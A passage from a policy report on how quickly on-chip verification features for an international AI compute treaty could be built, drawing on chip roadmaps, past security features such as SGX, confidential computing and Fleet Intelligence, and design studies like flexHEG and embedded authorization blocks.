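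At its conference in March 2026, Nvidia put demand for Blackwell and Rubin alone at at least $1 trillion through 2027. TSMC already had both designs, so all that hardware will go into data centers without any newly specified circuit.

Building a factory takes much longer than ramping up production of a chip. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. Nvidia celebrated the plant's first Blackwell wafer in October 2025, more than five years after the announcement. A verification feature does not need its own factory, because it is a small part of a design that an existing plant would make anyway. The Arizona timeline is therefore not evidence that chip features take half a decade, though people sometimes cite such numbers that way.

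Moving a design to another company's plant is an intermediate case. Each manufacturer has its own rules for transistors and wiring, so engineers have to lay out much of the chip again. Tesla is using both TSMC and Samsung to make its AI5 processor, and the Samsung version taped out several months after the TSMC one (Shilov, 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*). If Nvidia has Intel make part of Feynman, as the unconfirmed report from July suggested, a verification feature on that part would have to fit Intel's schedule as well.

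New factories matter more for China. American and allied export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of the country, and Chinese companies are trying to build more capacity with older equipment. The lack of advanced machines limits how many accelerators of any design they can make, and therefore how soon chips with a new feature could outnumber those without it.

### Google, OpenAI and Huawei

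Some accelerators take less than three years. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that they had designed, tested, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, about as long as Rubin needed from tape-out to delivery. But the first TPU was a much simpler product. It could only run models that were already trained, and it used low-precision arithmetic. Google made it on a process that was several years old and plugged it into ordinary servers. It had no high-bandwidth memory and no fast links to other TPUs.

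OpenAI's accelerator is a better comparison for a modern training chip. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership in October 2025, they had been working on the chip for about 18 months and planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026. On that schedule, the whole project would take 27 to 32 months, not far short of the three years that Petrie and Aarne cite for Nvidia.

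The first TPU is still a useful precedent for verification chips that would sit outside the accelerator, such as the checking processor of a flexHEG or a microcontroller that hashes model weights. These chips have more in common with the first TPU than with Rubin because they would do a narrow job and use an old process. A determined company could plausibly finish one in a year or two, which is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to three years for such a retrofit.

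An agreement between the United States and China would have to account for Chinese release schedules as well as Nvidia's. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of accelerators, published a roadmap for its Ascend line in September 2025. It scheduled the Ascend 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the fourth quarter, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028. As at Nvidia, yearly releases do not mean a new design every year. The two 950 models share one die and differ in their memory, so a feature left out of that die would have been missing from both.

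Huawei and Nvidia plan to release the Ascend 970 and Feynman within months of each other. If Huawei takes as long as Nvidia did between tape-out and delivery, the 970 will tape out between August and November 2027, inside the window estimated for Feynman. That overlap would suit negotiators who wanted matching features on both sides, but it depends on both companies keeping to their roadmaps and on Huawei matching Nvidia's pace. Huawei may have to finish its design earlier to ship at the same time, because Chinese factories lack the newest lithography machines and have to print the finest patterns in several passes, which adds steps to making each wafer.

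States would need to agree on what the evidence means before either company could build its circuit, though the circuits could differ. If one side's chips were a generation late, the other side could hardly rely on them, and an agreement requiring equal checks would have to wait for the slower company.

### How far AI can shorten the cycle

AI can help most before tape-out. An agent called Design Conductor designed a small accelerator in 80 hours, which shows how fast the early steps can go when the chip has a single, well-defined task. The result does not apply directly to a GPU like Rubin, which has hundreds of billions of transistors and must run software that does not exist yet.

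Companies that make large chips have reported more modest savings. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that moving a library of basic circuit cells to a new process used to take about ten people most of a year, and that a few GPUs could now do most of the work in days. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange the blocks of several TPU generations in hours, compared with weeks or months for human engineers, though some outside researchers dispute that it beats good conventional software. In October 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's models had found ways to shrink parts of its chip that people had already optimized. He said the engineers usually had the same ideas on their lists and would have reached them about a month later.

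Saving a month is not much in a project of more than two years. But AI models have improved a great deal since that remark and are now good at the kind of programming and proof that pre-silicon testing requires, so larger savings on the generation after Feynman would not be surprising. Even then, simulating a whole chip will take machine time, and people will have to decide what the chip should do. For a treaty feature, experts from each state would also want to examine the design themselves.

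Nvidia's dates do not yet show a shorter cycle. Its architectures remain two years apart, as the company planned in 2024 and 2025. Any time its engineers have saved may have gone into designing more chips at once, which Huang considers necessary because AI models are growing so fast.

Software can speed up calculations and raise yield in the factory, but each wafer still has to pass through every machine. Nvidia said in 2023 that its software could cut the computation for one mask from two weeks to one night. TSMC also uses Nvidia software in its plants to improve speed, efficiency and yield. A higher yield means more good chips from each wafer and might have let Nvidia avoid the Blackwell correction, but it does not get the first wafer finished any sooner.

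Rubin's dates, combined with the three-year figure for the whole cycle, give a rough idea of how much there is to save:

| Step | Approximate time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, design and pre-silicon testing | 22 months | Potentially most of it |
| Masks, first wafers and packaging | 4 to 5 months | Mask calculations |
| Bring-up and corrections | 2 to 3 months | Finding faults and writing firmware |
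| Production wafers, packaging and server assembly | 7 months | Very little |
| Installation by a large cloud company | 1 to 2 months | Software setup |

The 22 months in the first row is the three-year total minus the 14 months from tape-out to delivery, so any error in the total affects only that row. If AI halved the work before tape-out, the time from the start of design to the first deliveries would fall from 36 months to 25. If it eliminated both the design work and the bring-up, the two passes through the factory would still take 11 or 12 months. Faster design would mostly help those who are late with a specification, since a team that can add and test a block in weeks can accept its specification much closer to tape-out.

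## Case histories: how long earlier restrictions and security features took

Nvidia's production dates show how fast a company can deliver a chip it already wants to sell. Security features that needed new circuits took roughly four to eight years to go from a public description to wide use, and some are still not widely used. When companies added a feature or restriction by changing a finished design, they did it within weeks or months.

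### Features that needed new circuits

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) are the oldest close precedent for an on-chip verification feature. They let a program run in an enclave, an area of memory that even the computer's operating system cannot read, and let the processor attest to a remote party what is running there. Intel described SGX publicly in June 2013 and launched the first processors with it, the Skylake series, in August 2015. Development took longer than the 26 months between those dates, because Intel must have settled much of the design before it published anything.

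The software took much longer. In *SGX Upstreaming Story*, Intel engineer Sakkinen (2019) traced the company's efforts to add SGX support to Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Intel sent the first patches in April 2016, eight months after the launch, but they worked only with enclaves that Intel had approved. Plans to let the machine's owner decide which enclaves to allow followed at a developers' conference later that year. The change also needed new hardware, which first appeared in the Gemini Lake processor in December 2017. Intel had started a new series of patches in September 2017 and was on version 22 two years later. Linux took in the code in December 2020, after 41 revisions and more than five years after Skylake's launch (Corbet, 2020, *5.11 Merge window, part 1*).

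Much of that delay came from a disagreement over who may approve protected code. Intel had built its answer into its chips, other people objected, and part of the fix had to wait for another processor. A treaty feature would raise the same question between governments. If its designers build the answer into the chip and one side later rejects it, the correction could take a chip generation.

Five years is too long as a minimum, though. Until 2020 Intel offered SGX through patches and a separately built kernel, according to Phoronix's *After Years Of Work With 40+ Revisions*, and determined users did not wait for Linux to include it. In September 2017 the messaging app Signal announced a system that used SGX to find a user's contacts without showing the address book to Signal's staff. Microsoft opened SGX machines to all its cloud customers in 2020. Data centers covered by an agreement could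 also install a special driver. Ordinary customers moved more slowly. In February 2022 Intel still supported the separate driver for people whose version of Linux was too old to include SGX.

Until April 2021, Intel offered SGX only on PC processors and smaller server chips, with at most a few hundred megabytes of protected memory. It then released a version for mainstream two-processor servers that raised the limit to hundreds of gigabytes. This came almost eight years after SGX was first described publicly, a wait about equal to the top of Petrie and Aarne's range for replacing accelerators, although the causes were different.

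In August 2018 researchers published an attack called Foreshadow that could extract the keys an SGX processor used to sign its attestations, so a forged attestation could look genuine. Intel issued updates and changed later processors. It then dropped SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation PC processors while continuing to develop it for servers and clouds, as Phoronix noted in *Intel SGX2 Support Poised To Land In Linux 5.20*. Some owners of new PCs could no longer play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs because the playback software depended on SGX. A chipmaker could also drop a verification feature if it had no reason to keep it in the next generation.

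Intel's second attempt, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine, so customers do not have to rewrite their programs around enclaves. Intel described the design in 2020 and 2021. The first processors with TDX came out in January 2023, but initially only a few large cloud companies could use it. TDX became generally available with the next generation of processors that December.

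Intel did more of the software in advance this time. Linux gained the code for a protected machine in July 2022, before the chips were on sale, but the code for the host, the computer that runs protected machines, took until July 2025. So even a company that had done this kind of project before needed about two and a half years after first silicon to complete the standard software, and four to five years from the first description.

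Nvidia's case is the most relevant because it concerns an AI accelerator. The company announced confidential computing for the H100 in March 2022 and shipped the first H100 systems that fall. It released the software to selected users in the summer of 2023 and to everyone in April 2024. For about 18 months, most customers could not use the confidential computing circuits in the GPUs they owned.

The first version protected work inside an H100 but did not encrypt the fast links between GPUs. Blackwell added encryption for those links, and this fall Rubin extended the protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs. Going from one protected GPU to a protected rack took about four and a half years and two more architectures. A frontier training run uses many racks, and a verifier would want evidence that covers all of them.

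Companies that design these features usually start with an easier case. They ship something useful to a few customers, find out what is missing and add it to the next chip. The first version of a new verification feature may therefore not be good enough for a treaty. A specification finished just in time for Feynman could easily need a second attempt in about 2030.

### Open roots of trust

The other two histories concern roots of trust with public designs. In November 2019, Google and several partners, including the British nonprofit lowRISC, announced OpenTitan, a small security chip that sits beside a computer's main processor and checks the software the computer starts with. The partners had test chips in 2023 and declared the design commercially available in February 2024. A year later, Google announced that the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton had started fabricating the production version,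 which Google planned to use first in Chromebooks.

OpenTitan took more than five years, which is a long time for such a simple chip. Google's first TPU, also a simple chip, took 15 months. But a single overlooked flaw in OpenTitan could undermine every machine that relied on it, a much more serious problem than an arithmetic mistake in a TPU. The partners also had to agree on the design and write documentation that outsiders could check.

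OpenTitan's history suggests that a device beside the accelerator may take longer to build than the estimated year or two if outsiders are to trust it. But engineers on the next project can reuse OpenTitan's published circuits and tests.

Caliptra is a security block that companies build into their own dies. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia published a draft specification in October 2022 and released version 1.0 in April 2024. Each company then had to integrate the block into a product and manufacture it. AMD planned its first products with Caliptra for 2026, about four years after the draft.

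Caliptra took those years to develop, though it does less than most proposed treaty features. It identifies a chip and measures its firmware, but does not count operations or determine whether the chip is training a model. Its second version added cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, so a chip built with the first version would lack a protection that customers soon wanted. This is an example of Ansari's worry about fixing cryptography in circuits too early.

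### Changes to finished designs

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining reached customers a week after the company announced it. Miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games, and on February 18, 2021, Nvidia said that its new RTX 3060 would mine the currency Ethereum at about half speed. Nvidia had prepared the limit before the announcement, so that week does not include the development time, but the company had not designed a new architecture for it. The limit relied on the driver, the card's firmware and checks involving the chip. That spring Nvidia extended it to most of its other new gaming cards, but not to cards it had already sold.

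Some users were mining at full speed within three weeks of the launch, despite Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining. Users had fully defeated the limit by May 2022, 15 months after it appeared. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia removed the limit soon afterwards.

The miners owned the cards and had a financial motive to defeat the limit. A state that wants to cheat on a treaty would be in a similar position, with far more money and better laboratories. But miners could defeat the limit without Nvidia ever seeing it. Attestation gives the verifier an advantage because a chip has to keep producing valid signatures. An owner who only disables the feature leaves a gap that an inspector can ask about, so a successful cheat must also forge the evidence.

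In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, having warned Nvidia by letter in August. In early November Nvidia confirmed the A800, a version of its A100 with links that carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and said that production had already begun. By March 2023 it had also adapted the H100 for China as the H800, cutting link speeds by more than half.

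Nvidia could move so fast because it only had to reduce a capability the chips already had. Manufacturers routinely sell several products from one die by disabling parts of it. Changing a setting can't add a secure operation counter to a chip that lacks the circuit for it. The case still supports CNAS's idea of putting general features on the die early and leaving them unused, because once the circuits exist, a government and a manufacturer can settle the rules for using them in weeks.

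The rules changed almost as quickly. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023) reported Nvidia's confirmation that new restrictions, issued a year after the first, covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia made another reduced chip, the H20, and in April 2025 the government required licenses for that too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model, which was competitive with leading Western models when it came out in December 2024.

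The restriction took months to implement and lasted about a year before the government that had prompted it decided it was too weak. A threshold hardwired into a chip would have been out of date before the chip reached customers. Designers of a treaty feature would do better to fix in hardware what the chip measures and let later negotiators choose the limits.

### Fleet Intelligence

The fastest recent case, and the closest to verification, is Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia service that data-center operators use to monitor their GPUs. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could estimate which country a chip was in (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, carried by The Standard). Nvidia then publicly described the service as optional and still in development. It became generally available in May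 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

The service went from optional to required for some customers in under a year. On November 30, 2026, when it already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Earlier that month, Bloomberg had reported that Southeast Asian providers needed to register to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

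The 100,000 GPUs covered by the tool are a small number compared with Nvidia's sales. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave no total for its installed GPUs, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. If every GPU brings in $50,000, including its share of the rack and network, last quarter's data-center revenue of $107.6 billion corresponds to about 2.2 million GPUs, or 100,000 every four or five days. The announcement also omitted the start date, the chip models covered and the consequences for an operator that refuses.

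Most of what the service measures concerns maintenance. Nvidia lists power, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth, hardware errors, the condition of the links between chips, and driver and firmware versions. A small program on the server collects the readings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. High utilization and power use might suggest that a group of machines was training a model, but they could equally come from machines busy answering users' questions. The readings don't include the number of operations in a training run or describe the model.

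The integrity check is closer to what a verifier would want. Nvidia's attestation service compares signed measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration with expected values, once a day or on request, and returns a pass or a fail. Within Fleet Intelligence, only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs support this check, so operators of Hopper chips such as the H100 can use only the monitoring.

Location is less certain. According to the Reuters report, the software was to time the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, the same principle as in the landmark scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe. The dashboard groups machines by "compute zone", and customers supply the zone names themselves. Under Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, they assigned machines to zones by hand. Under the later guide, Nvidia's *Inventory*, they pass the name through the agent, and the dashboard shows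 a machine as unassigned if they pass nothing. Because owners choose the names, the zones are useful for organizing a fleet but have no value as evidence against them.

Nvidia's terms for confidential computing also allow it to collect a customer's internet address and the certificates that uniquely identify a GPU when it provides attestation. An internet address gives a rough location but is not hard to disguise. Timing is stronger evidence, though Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably distinguish a data center in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, where many of Malaysia's data centers are.

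The service depends on the customer's cooperation throughout. The customer installs the agent, obtains a token and enrolls each machine. Sending data to Nvidia is only one of several output options, according to Nvidia's *Architecture*. Nvidia explains in *Usage* that an administrator can remove a machine with a single command, after which the agent sends Nvidia nothing until someone enrolls the machine again. The tool also doesn't reveal GPUs that an owner never enrolled, so an auditor would have to compare the enrolled chips with sales records and ask about any that were missing.

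The service was a weak defense against smugglers when it was purely optional, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The new requirement changes the incentives but not the technology. A company can still remove its machines, but it may lose access to the next shipment. One reseller with a Malaysian hub told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that it would gladly adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. This pressure works on businesses that need to keep buying from Nvidia, but it would have little effect on a state that already had the chips it wanted or bought them from Huawei.

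Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that firmware and software features can spread within a year, but its integrity check took longer to develop than its dates suggest. The check uses keys and measurement circuits that Nvidia developed for confidential computing, which it had sold since the H100. The attestation part reached general release in this form more than four years after Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022.

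### Comparing the two groups

| Feature | Public description or decision | First silicon or release | Wide deployment | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New circuits** | | | | |
| SGX | June 2013 | August 2015 | Standard Linux support December 2020; mainstream servers April 2021 | Researchers extracted signing keys in 2018; Intel dropped it from newer PC chips |
| TDX | 2020 to 2021 | January 2023 | General sale from December 2023; standard Linux host support July 2025 | Large cloud companies offer it |
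| Nvidia confidential computing | March 2022 | Fall 2022; general software release April 2024 | Full racks from fall 2026 | Nvidia extended it in Blackwell and Rubin |
| OpenTitan | November 2019 | Test chips 2023 | Production began in 2025 | Others can reuse the design |
| Caliptra | October 2022 | Version 1.0 of the design April 2024 | Still under way; AMD products planned for 2026 | Version 2 added newer cryptography |
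| **Finished designs** | | | | |
| Mining limit | February 18, 2021 | February 25, 2021 | Most new gaming cards by summer 2021 | Users fully defeated it by May 2022 |
| A800 | October 2022 rules | By November 2022 | 2023, in China | New US rules covered it in October 2023 |
| H800 | October 2022 rules | By March 2023 | 2023, in China | New US rules covered it in October 2023 |
| Fleet Intelligence | December 2025 | General release May 2026 | More than 100,000 GPUs by November 30, 2026, a small share of the total | Nvidia made it mandatory for non-US neoclouds |

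The slow group broadly supports the published forecasts. SGX, TDX and OpenTitan took roughly two years or more from a public description to first silicon, which agrees with the informal estimate for a change to the die. Nvidia announced the H100's confidential computing only about half a year before the first systems shipped. It must have finished the chip's design by the time of the announcement, so the interval doesn't show how long the design took. The four to eight years to wide use roughly match Petrie and Aarne's total, but this is partly a coincidence, because their total includes the time for old accelerators to become obsolete, while much of the time for SGX and TDX went to software and staggered product launches. The histories also start when a company chose to publish, usually some way into the design. A treaty feature specified from outside would start earlier, before the manufacturer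 had agreed to build it.

Forecasts that end at the first shipment leave out the delay for software. General software for the H100's confidential computing came about 18 months after the first systems. If a feature in Feynman shipped in late 2028 and its software took as long, inspectors could not use it before 2030. Most of that delay is avoidable, because programmers can work from a specification and test their code on simulated chips, as Intel did for half of TDX. AI agents can now also write much of the code, though they would help less with a dispute like the one over who could approve SGX enclaves.

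### Commercial motives and rival states

Almost all these projects served the business of the company that carried them out. Cloud customers wanted to keep their data private, so Intel and Nvidia sold confidential computing. Google wanted OpenTitan to protect its own machines. The A800 and H800 kept Nvidia's Chinese sales going. The mining limit helped Nvidia separate gamers from miners, and it launched a different line of cards for miners on the same day. Even Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for reducing breakdowns.

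A secure counter of training operations has no comparable customer, since few data-center operators would pay for a circuit designed to report on them to a foreign government. It would take a law, a large government order or a condition on export licenses to get a manufacturer to include one, and officials would have to keep up the pressure for several chip generations. Otherwise the manufacturer could drop the feature, as Intel dropped SGX from its PC processors. Treaty designers can reduce this problem by building on functions that customers already buy, such as attestation, which has survived three Nvidia architectures partly because banks and hospitals want it too.

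None of the companies had to convince a rival state, either. With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia makes the chip, supplies the expected measurements and decides whether the chip passes. The US government may accept that arrangement from an American company it can prosecute. A Chinese inspector would have to trust a company subject to US law, and the US government would have the same problem with Huawei.

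After American politicians proposed location checks, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its products contained backdoors. Nvidia replied in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). When it presented Fleet Intelligence that December, Nvidia repeated the assurance and promised to publish the agent's source code. Customers can use that code to check what the agent sends, but not what the GPU's own circuits and firmware do.

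OpenTitan and Caliptra go further, because outsiders can read their circuit designs. A rival state would still need proof that the factory had made the published design and added nothing to it, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. It would also want a say in the design. Caliptra is the nearest precedent for such joint work. Its founders, four American companies with similar needs and no reason to suspect one another of spying, took 18 months to get from a draft to version 1.0.

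## Design studies: which new on-die features are ready to specify

The main proposals for treaty features that need new circuits are flexHEG, embedded authorization blocks and on-chip metering. In April, Ansari found that nobody had fabricated flexHEG or the authorization blocks, or tested them against physical attack. Ansari rated all three proposals "requires R&D", which means technically plausible but without a working prototype. The argument for urgency assumes that these features are as well defined as Caliptra was when its founders were building it, and that chip designers are only waiting for the specification. Ansari's rating covers each design as a whole, though, and some parts are much closer to ready than others.

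### FlexHEG

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea published on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, claims that local checks on each device would make chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections unnecessary. The less ambitious *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for active oversight of the devices, because a state could compromise the factory, tamper with devices inside a known data center or stockpile ordinary chips. Oversight makes the hardware easier to specify. If inspectors visit, the enclosure only has to show that someone opened it, whereas an unattended device would have to disable the accelerator before an attacker got in.

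Petrie and Aarne favor a version with an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. Before a training run, the operator declares which accelerators may communicate. The checking processor beside each one looks up the public keys of its permitted partners, generates a session key and sends it to them encrypted. The interlock then encrypts everything that leaves, so chips outside the declared group can't read it. The developer's software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it, and the checking processor recomputes a random portion of the results to check that they match. At the end, the checking processor signs a certificate that the run followed the rule, without disclosing the model.

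The method for counting the computation behind a model shows how detailed parts of the design are. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip simply adds the tally it receives to its own, A ends up with 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. Petrie and Aarne instead have every interlock keep a table with one entry per accelerator. The interlock attaches this table to everything it sends, and the receiver keeps the highest value it has seen for each entry. The total is

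*C* = Σᵢ max(*cᵢ*)

where *cᵢ* stands for the counts reported for accelerator *i*. In the example it comes to 2,000 + 1,000. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a million accelerators need a table of roughly 30 megabytes, which is small beside the gigabytes they normally exchange.

A developer might still pass off a half-trained model as new data from outside. To prevent this, the interlock could accept large amounts of data only if an auditor had inspected the data or had seen its hash months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ operations over successive runs.

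All of this assumes that each interlock has an accurate count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether that count comes from performance counters, the code sent to the chip or an estimate based on power use. Engineers could start programming the part that combines the counts, but the part that produces them, which might need new circuits on the die, is still undefined. Verifying more general claims, such as that no reinforcement learning took place, is further off. It would require a log of every operation, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would grow by a gigabyte per second for 100,000 accelerators.

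The main cost in speed comes from encryption. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate a byte, and an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. The share of its computing power needed to protect a link that carries *B* bytes a second is therefore

75*B* / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

This gives about 0.5% for the chip's connection to the wider network, 3% for its fast links to other GPUs and 11% for its memory. As a rough guide, they think developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in normal conditions and 5% if regulators required it. Encrypting the memory would therefore be too expensive without dedicated circuits. The fast links are less of a problem, since Nvidia already encrypts them in Blackwell and Rubin, though a flexHEG would also need control over the keys. The estimate covers only arithmetic, and Ansari considers it an open question how much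 performance would be lost by passing all the chip's traffic through another processor.

Designers also have to decide where to put the interlock and how much hardware to enclose. The interlock could be on the die, on a small die beside it, in the memory stack or on the network card. An enclosure around a single chip has to let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to build, but someone has to open it whenever a part fails. Petrie and Aarne recommend that an outside team start with the network card and adapt the design for other locations later. A team that follows this advice will not have a flexHEG block for the die until the network card version works.

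### Embedded authorization blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, comes closer to something a chip designer could use. It scatters thousands of small blocks across the die, each controlling a minor but necessary piece of the chip's work, such as a switch that routes data left or right. Every block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the logic it controls does not work.
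2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorizes use.
3. The authorizer signs the nonce with a private key and returns the signature as a license.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and, if it is valid, raises the allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its logic again.

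The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old license. If a million chips each have 10,000 blocks, and each block receives two licenses a day for five years, the total is about 3.65 × 10¹³ licenses. There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is around 10⁻²⁵.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic beside them, and then do the same to thousands of other chips. Normally an attacker needs only one success. Petrie also proposes mixing in blocks that work differently, in case someone breaks the main method. One variant uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years of monthly licenses, plus some extra ones for restarts, an eavesdropper would know about half the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge a license, which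 would take about a year at one guess per second.

The blocks would take up little of the chip's area. Each block's signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, which account for nearly all of the block's 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add protection against voltage glitches and against attackers who infer secrets from timing or power use. But even if that protection tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 1.5% of an H100. Fitting thousands of blocks into a finished layout would be harder, and a faulty block could stop a paying customer's chip.

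The design exists only on paper, though its random number generator and signature checker are based on published circuits. An engineering team could build a test chip from it. A production chip would first require a political decision about who will hold the private key, because the matching public key is part of the masks and must be fixed before tape-out. Petrie leaves that decision out of scope. Several states could hold shares of the private key so that no state could issue or withhold licenses alone, but they would have to agree on the first holders.

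The blocks are also better at enforcement than at verification. The licenses issued to a chip are useful evidence of the most it can have computed, but they don't show what it computed or which other chips it worked with. Petrie mentions a signed log of each block's activity only as future work.

### On-chip metering

A secure meter would be the simplest of the new circuits. Signals from the arithmetic units would advance a counter that software could read but not reset, and the root of trust would sign the total together with the time and the chip's identity. O'Gara and colleagues list the necessary parts, including secure meters, counters that only go up, protected memory and clocks. The only die-area figure Ansari gives for any kind of metering is for Petrie's blocks. A plain counter is much smaller than a signature checker, so area is unlikely to be an obstacle.

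Even so, a specification would have to settle details that proposals for agreements usually skip. For example, a 64-bit counter would overflow in under three hours on an H100 performing 8-bit operations at full speed. Petrie and Aarne allow 96 bits, which would last more than a million years. Designers would also need to know whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, and whether to count multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

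Deciding what the total should mean is harder. Like Fleet Intelligence's readings, a count from one chip cannot distinguish training from serving users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes hardware caps on computation but makes them dependent on flexHEG, and it notes that developers could still evade them by splitting a task into smaller ones. Ansari adds that developers can improve a model by copying the abilities of a larger one or by using more computation when the model answers questions, and a limit on training would miss both. A raw counter could be ready to specify after a few months of work on definitions, but a meter that can establish whether a state has complied with a treaty still requires research.

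### What exists in hardware

Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator. These measurements can help identify the type of workload, but they do not test the interlock. A team listed in PL Network's project directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and other venues. Demonstrations can show that a device works, but not that it can survive an attack by a government laboratory.

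*WADJET* (2026), published in November, after Ansari's assessment, describes experiments with authorizing jobs on accelerators built on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Its scheme approves each job as a whole, whereas in Petrie's design every block checks its own license. FPGA experiments can find errors in the logic of such a scheme, but they cannot show how well thousands of blocks would resist tampering on a leading-edge die.

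Limited funding is one reason progress has been slow. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes a three-year program costing about $30 million to produce a mature flexHEG prototype, which industry would then develop into a product. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms of all kinds. A three-year program that began this winter would finish around the end of 2029, after Feynman's planned release.

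| Proposal | What exists | Estimated cost | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Paper design; prototype that measures power | 0.5 to 11% of computing power for encryption, depending on the link | Location of the interlock; size of the enclosure; how to check general claims |
| Embedded authorization blocks | Paper design using published circuits | About 0.5% of an H100's die for 10,000 blocks, before extra protection | Which logic to control; who holds the keys |
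| On-chip metering | Debugging counters on current chips; paper designs for secure meters | Probably well under 1% of the die | What to count; how to combine counts from many chips |

### Trusting a rival's chip

A bank that uses confidential computing trusts the chip's designer and worries about the cloud company. An inspector in a rival state would have to worry about the designer, the factory and the data center's operator, who might all be working for the same government. Such hardware has a mixed security record even under the bank's easier conditions. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a highly certified Intel security module with a laptop, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

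Suppose China wanted to check American accelerators in an American data center. Its experts would need the design, a way to search it for backdoors, and proof that the installed chips match it. For that proof, technicians could take a random sample, strip the chips layer by layer and scan the circuits with an electron microscope. If someone has altered a fraction *f* of the chips, a sample of *n* includes at least one altered chip with probability

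1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, destroying the sample would cost about $9 million, which a state could easily afford.

A backdoor in the design itself is harder to find, because it is in every chip and matches the drawings. Experts would have to recognize that a normal-looking circuit has a second purpose. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* describes the available methods as labor-intensive, and its case study concentrates on one module of an open-source Nvidia accelerator. The two states would also need a secure way to revoke the designer's firmware-signing key and replace it with one that neither state controls alone.

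Flaws in the circuits would be very expensive to correct. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. They also point out that chip companies gain more from speed and early release than from security, which often slows chips and delays their release.

For these reasons, many researchers would rather put the verification logic on a separate, simpler chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same check on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result, or using FPGAs, whose regular structure may make alterations easier to spot. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to avoid the need for a trusted processor. Its design would use passive optical splitters to copy traffic entering and leaving the cluster, then record hashes of it. The parts are either already established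 or can be built from commercial hardware, though the design as a whole is still conceptual. The amount of data appears manageable, since the paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends about 40 gigabytes a second to its users, less than half of what a single modern network card can process.

### General-purpose hooks

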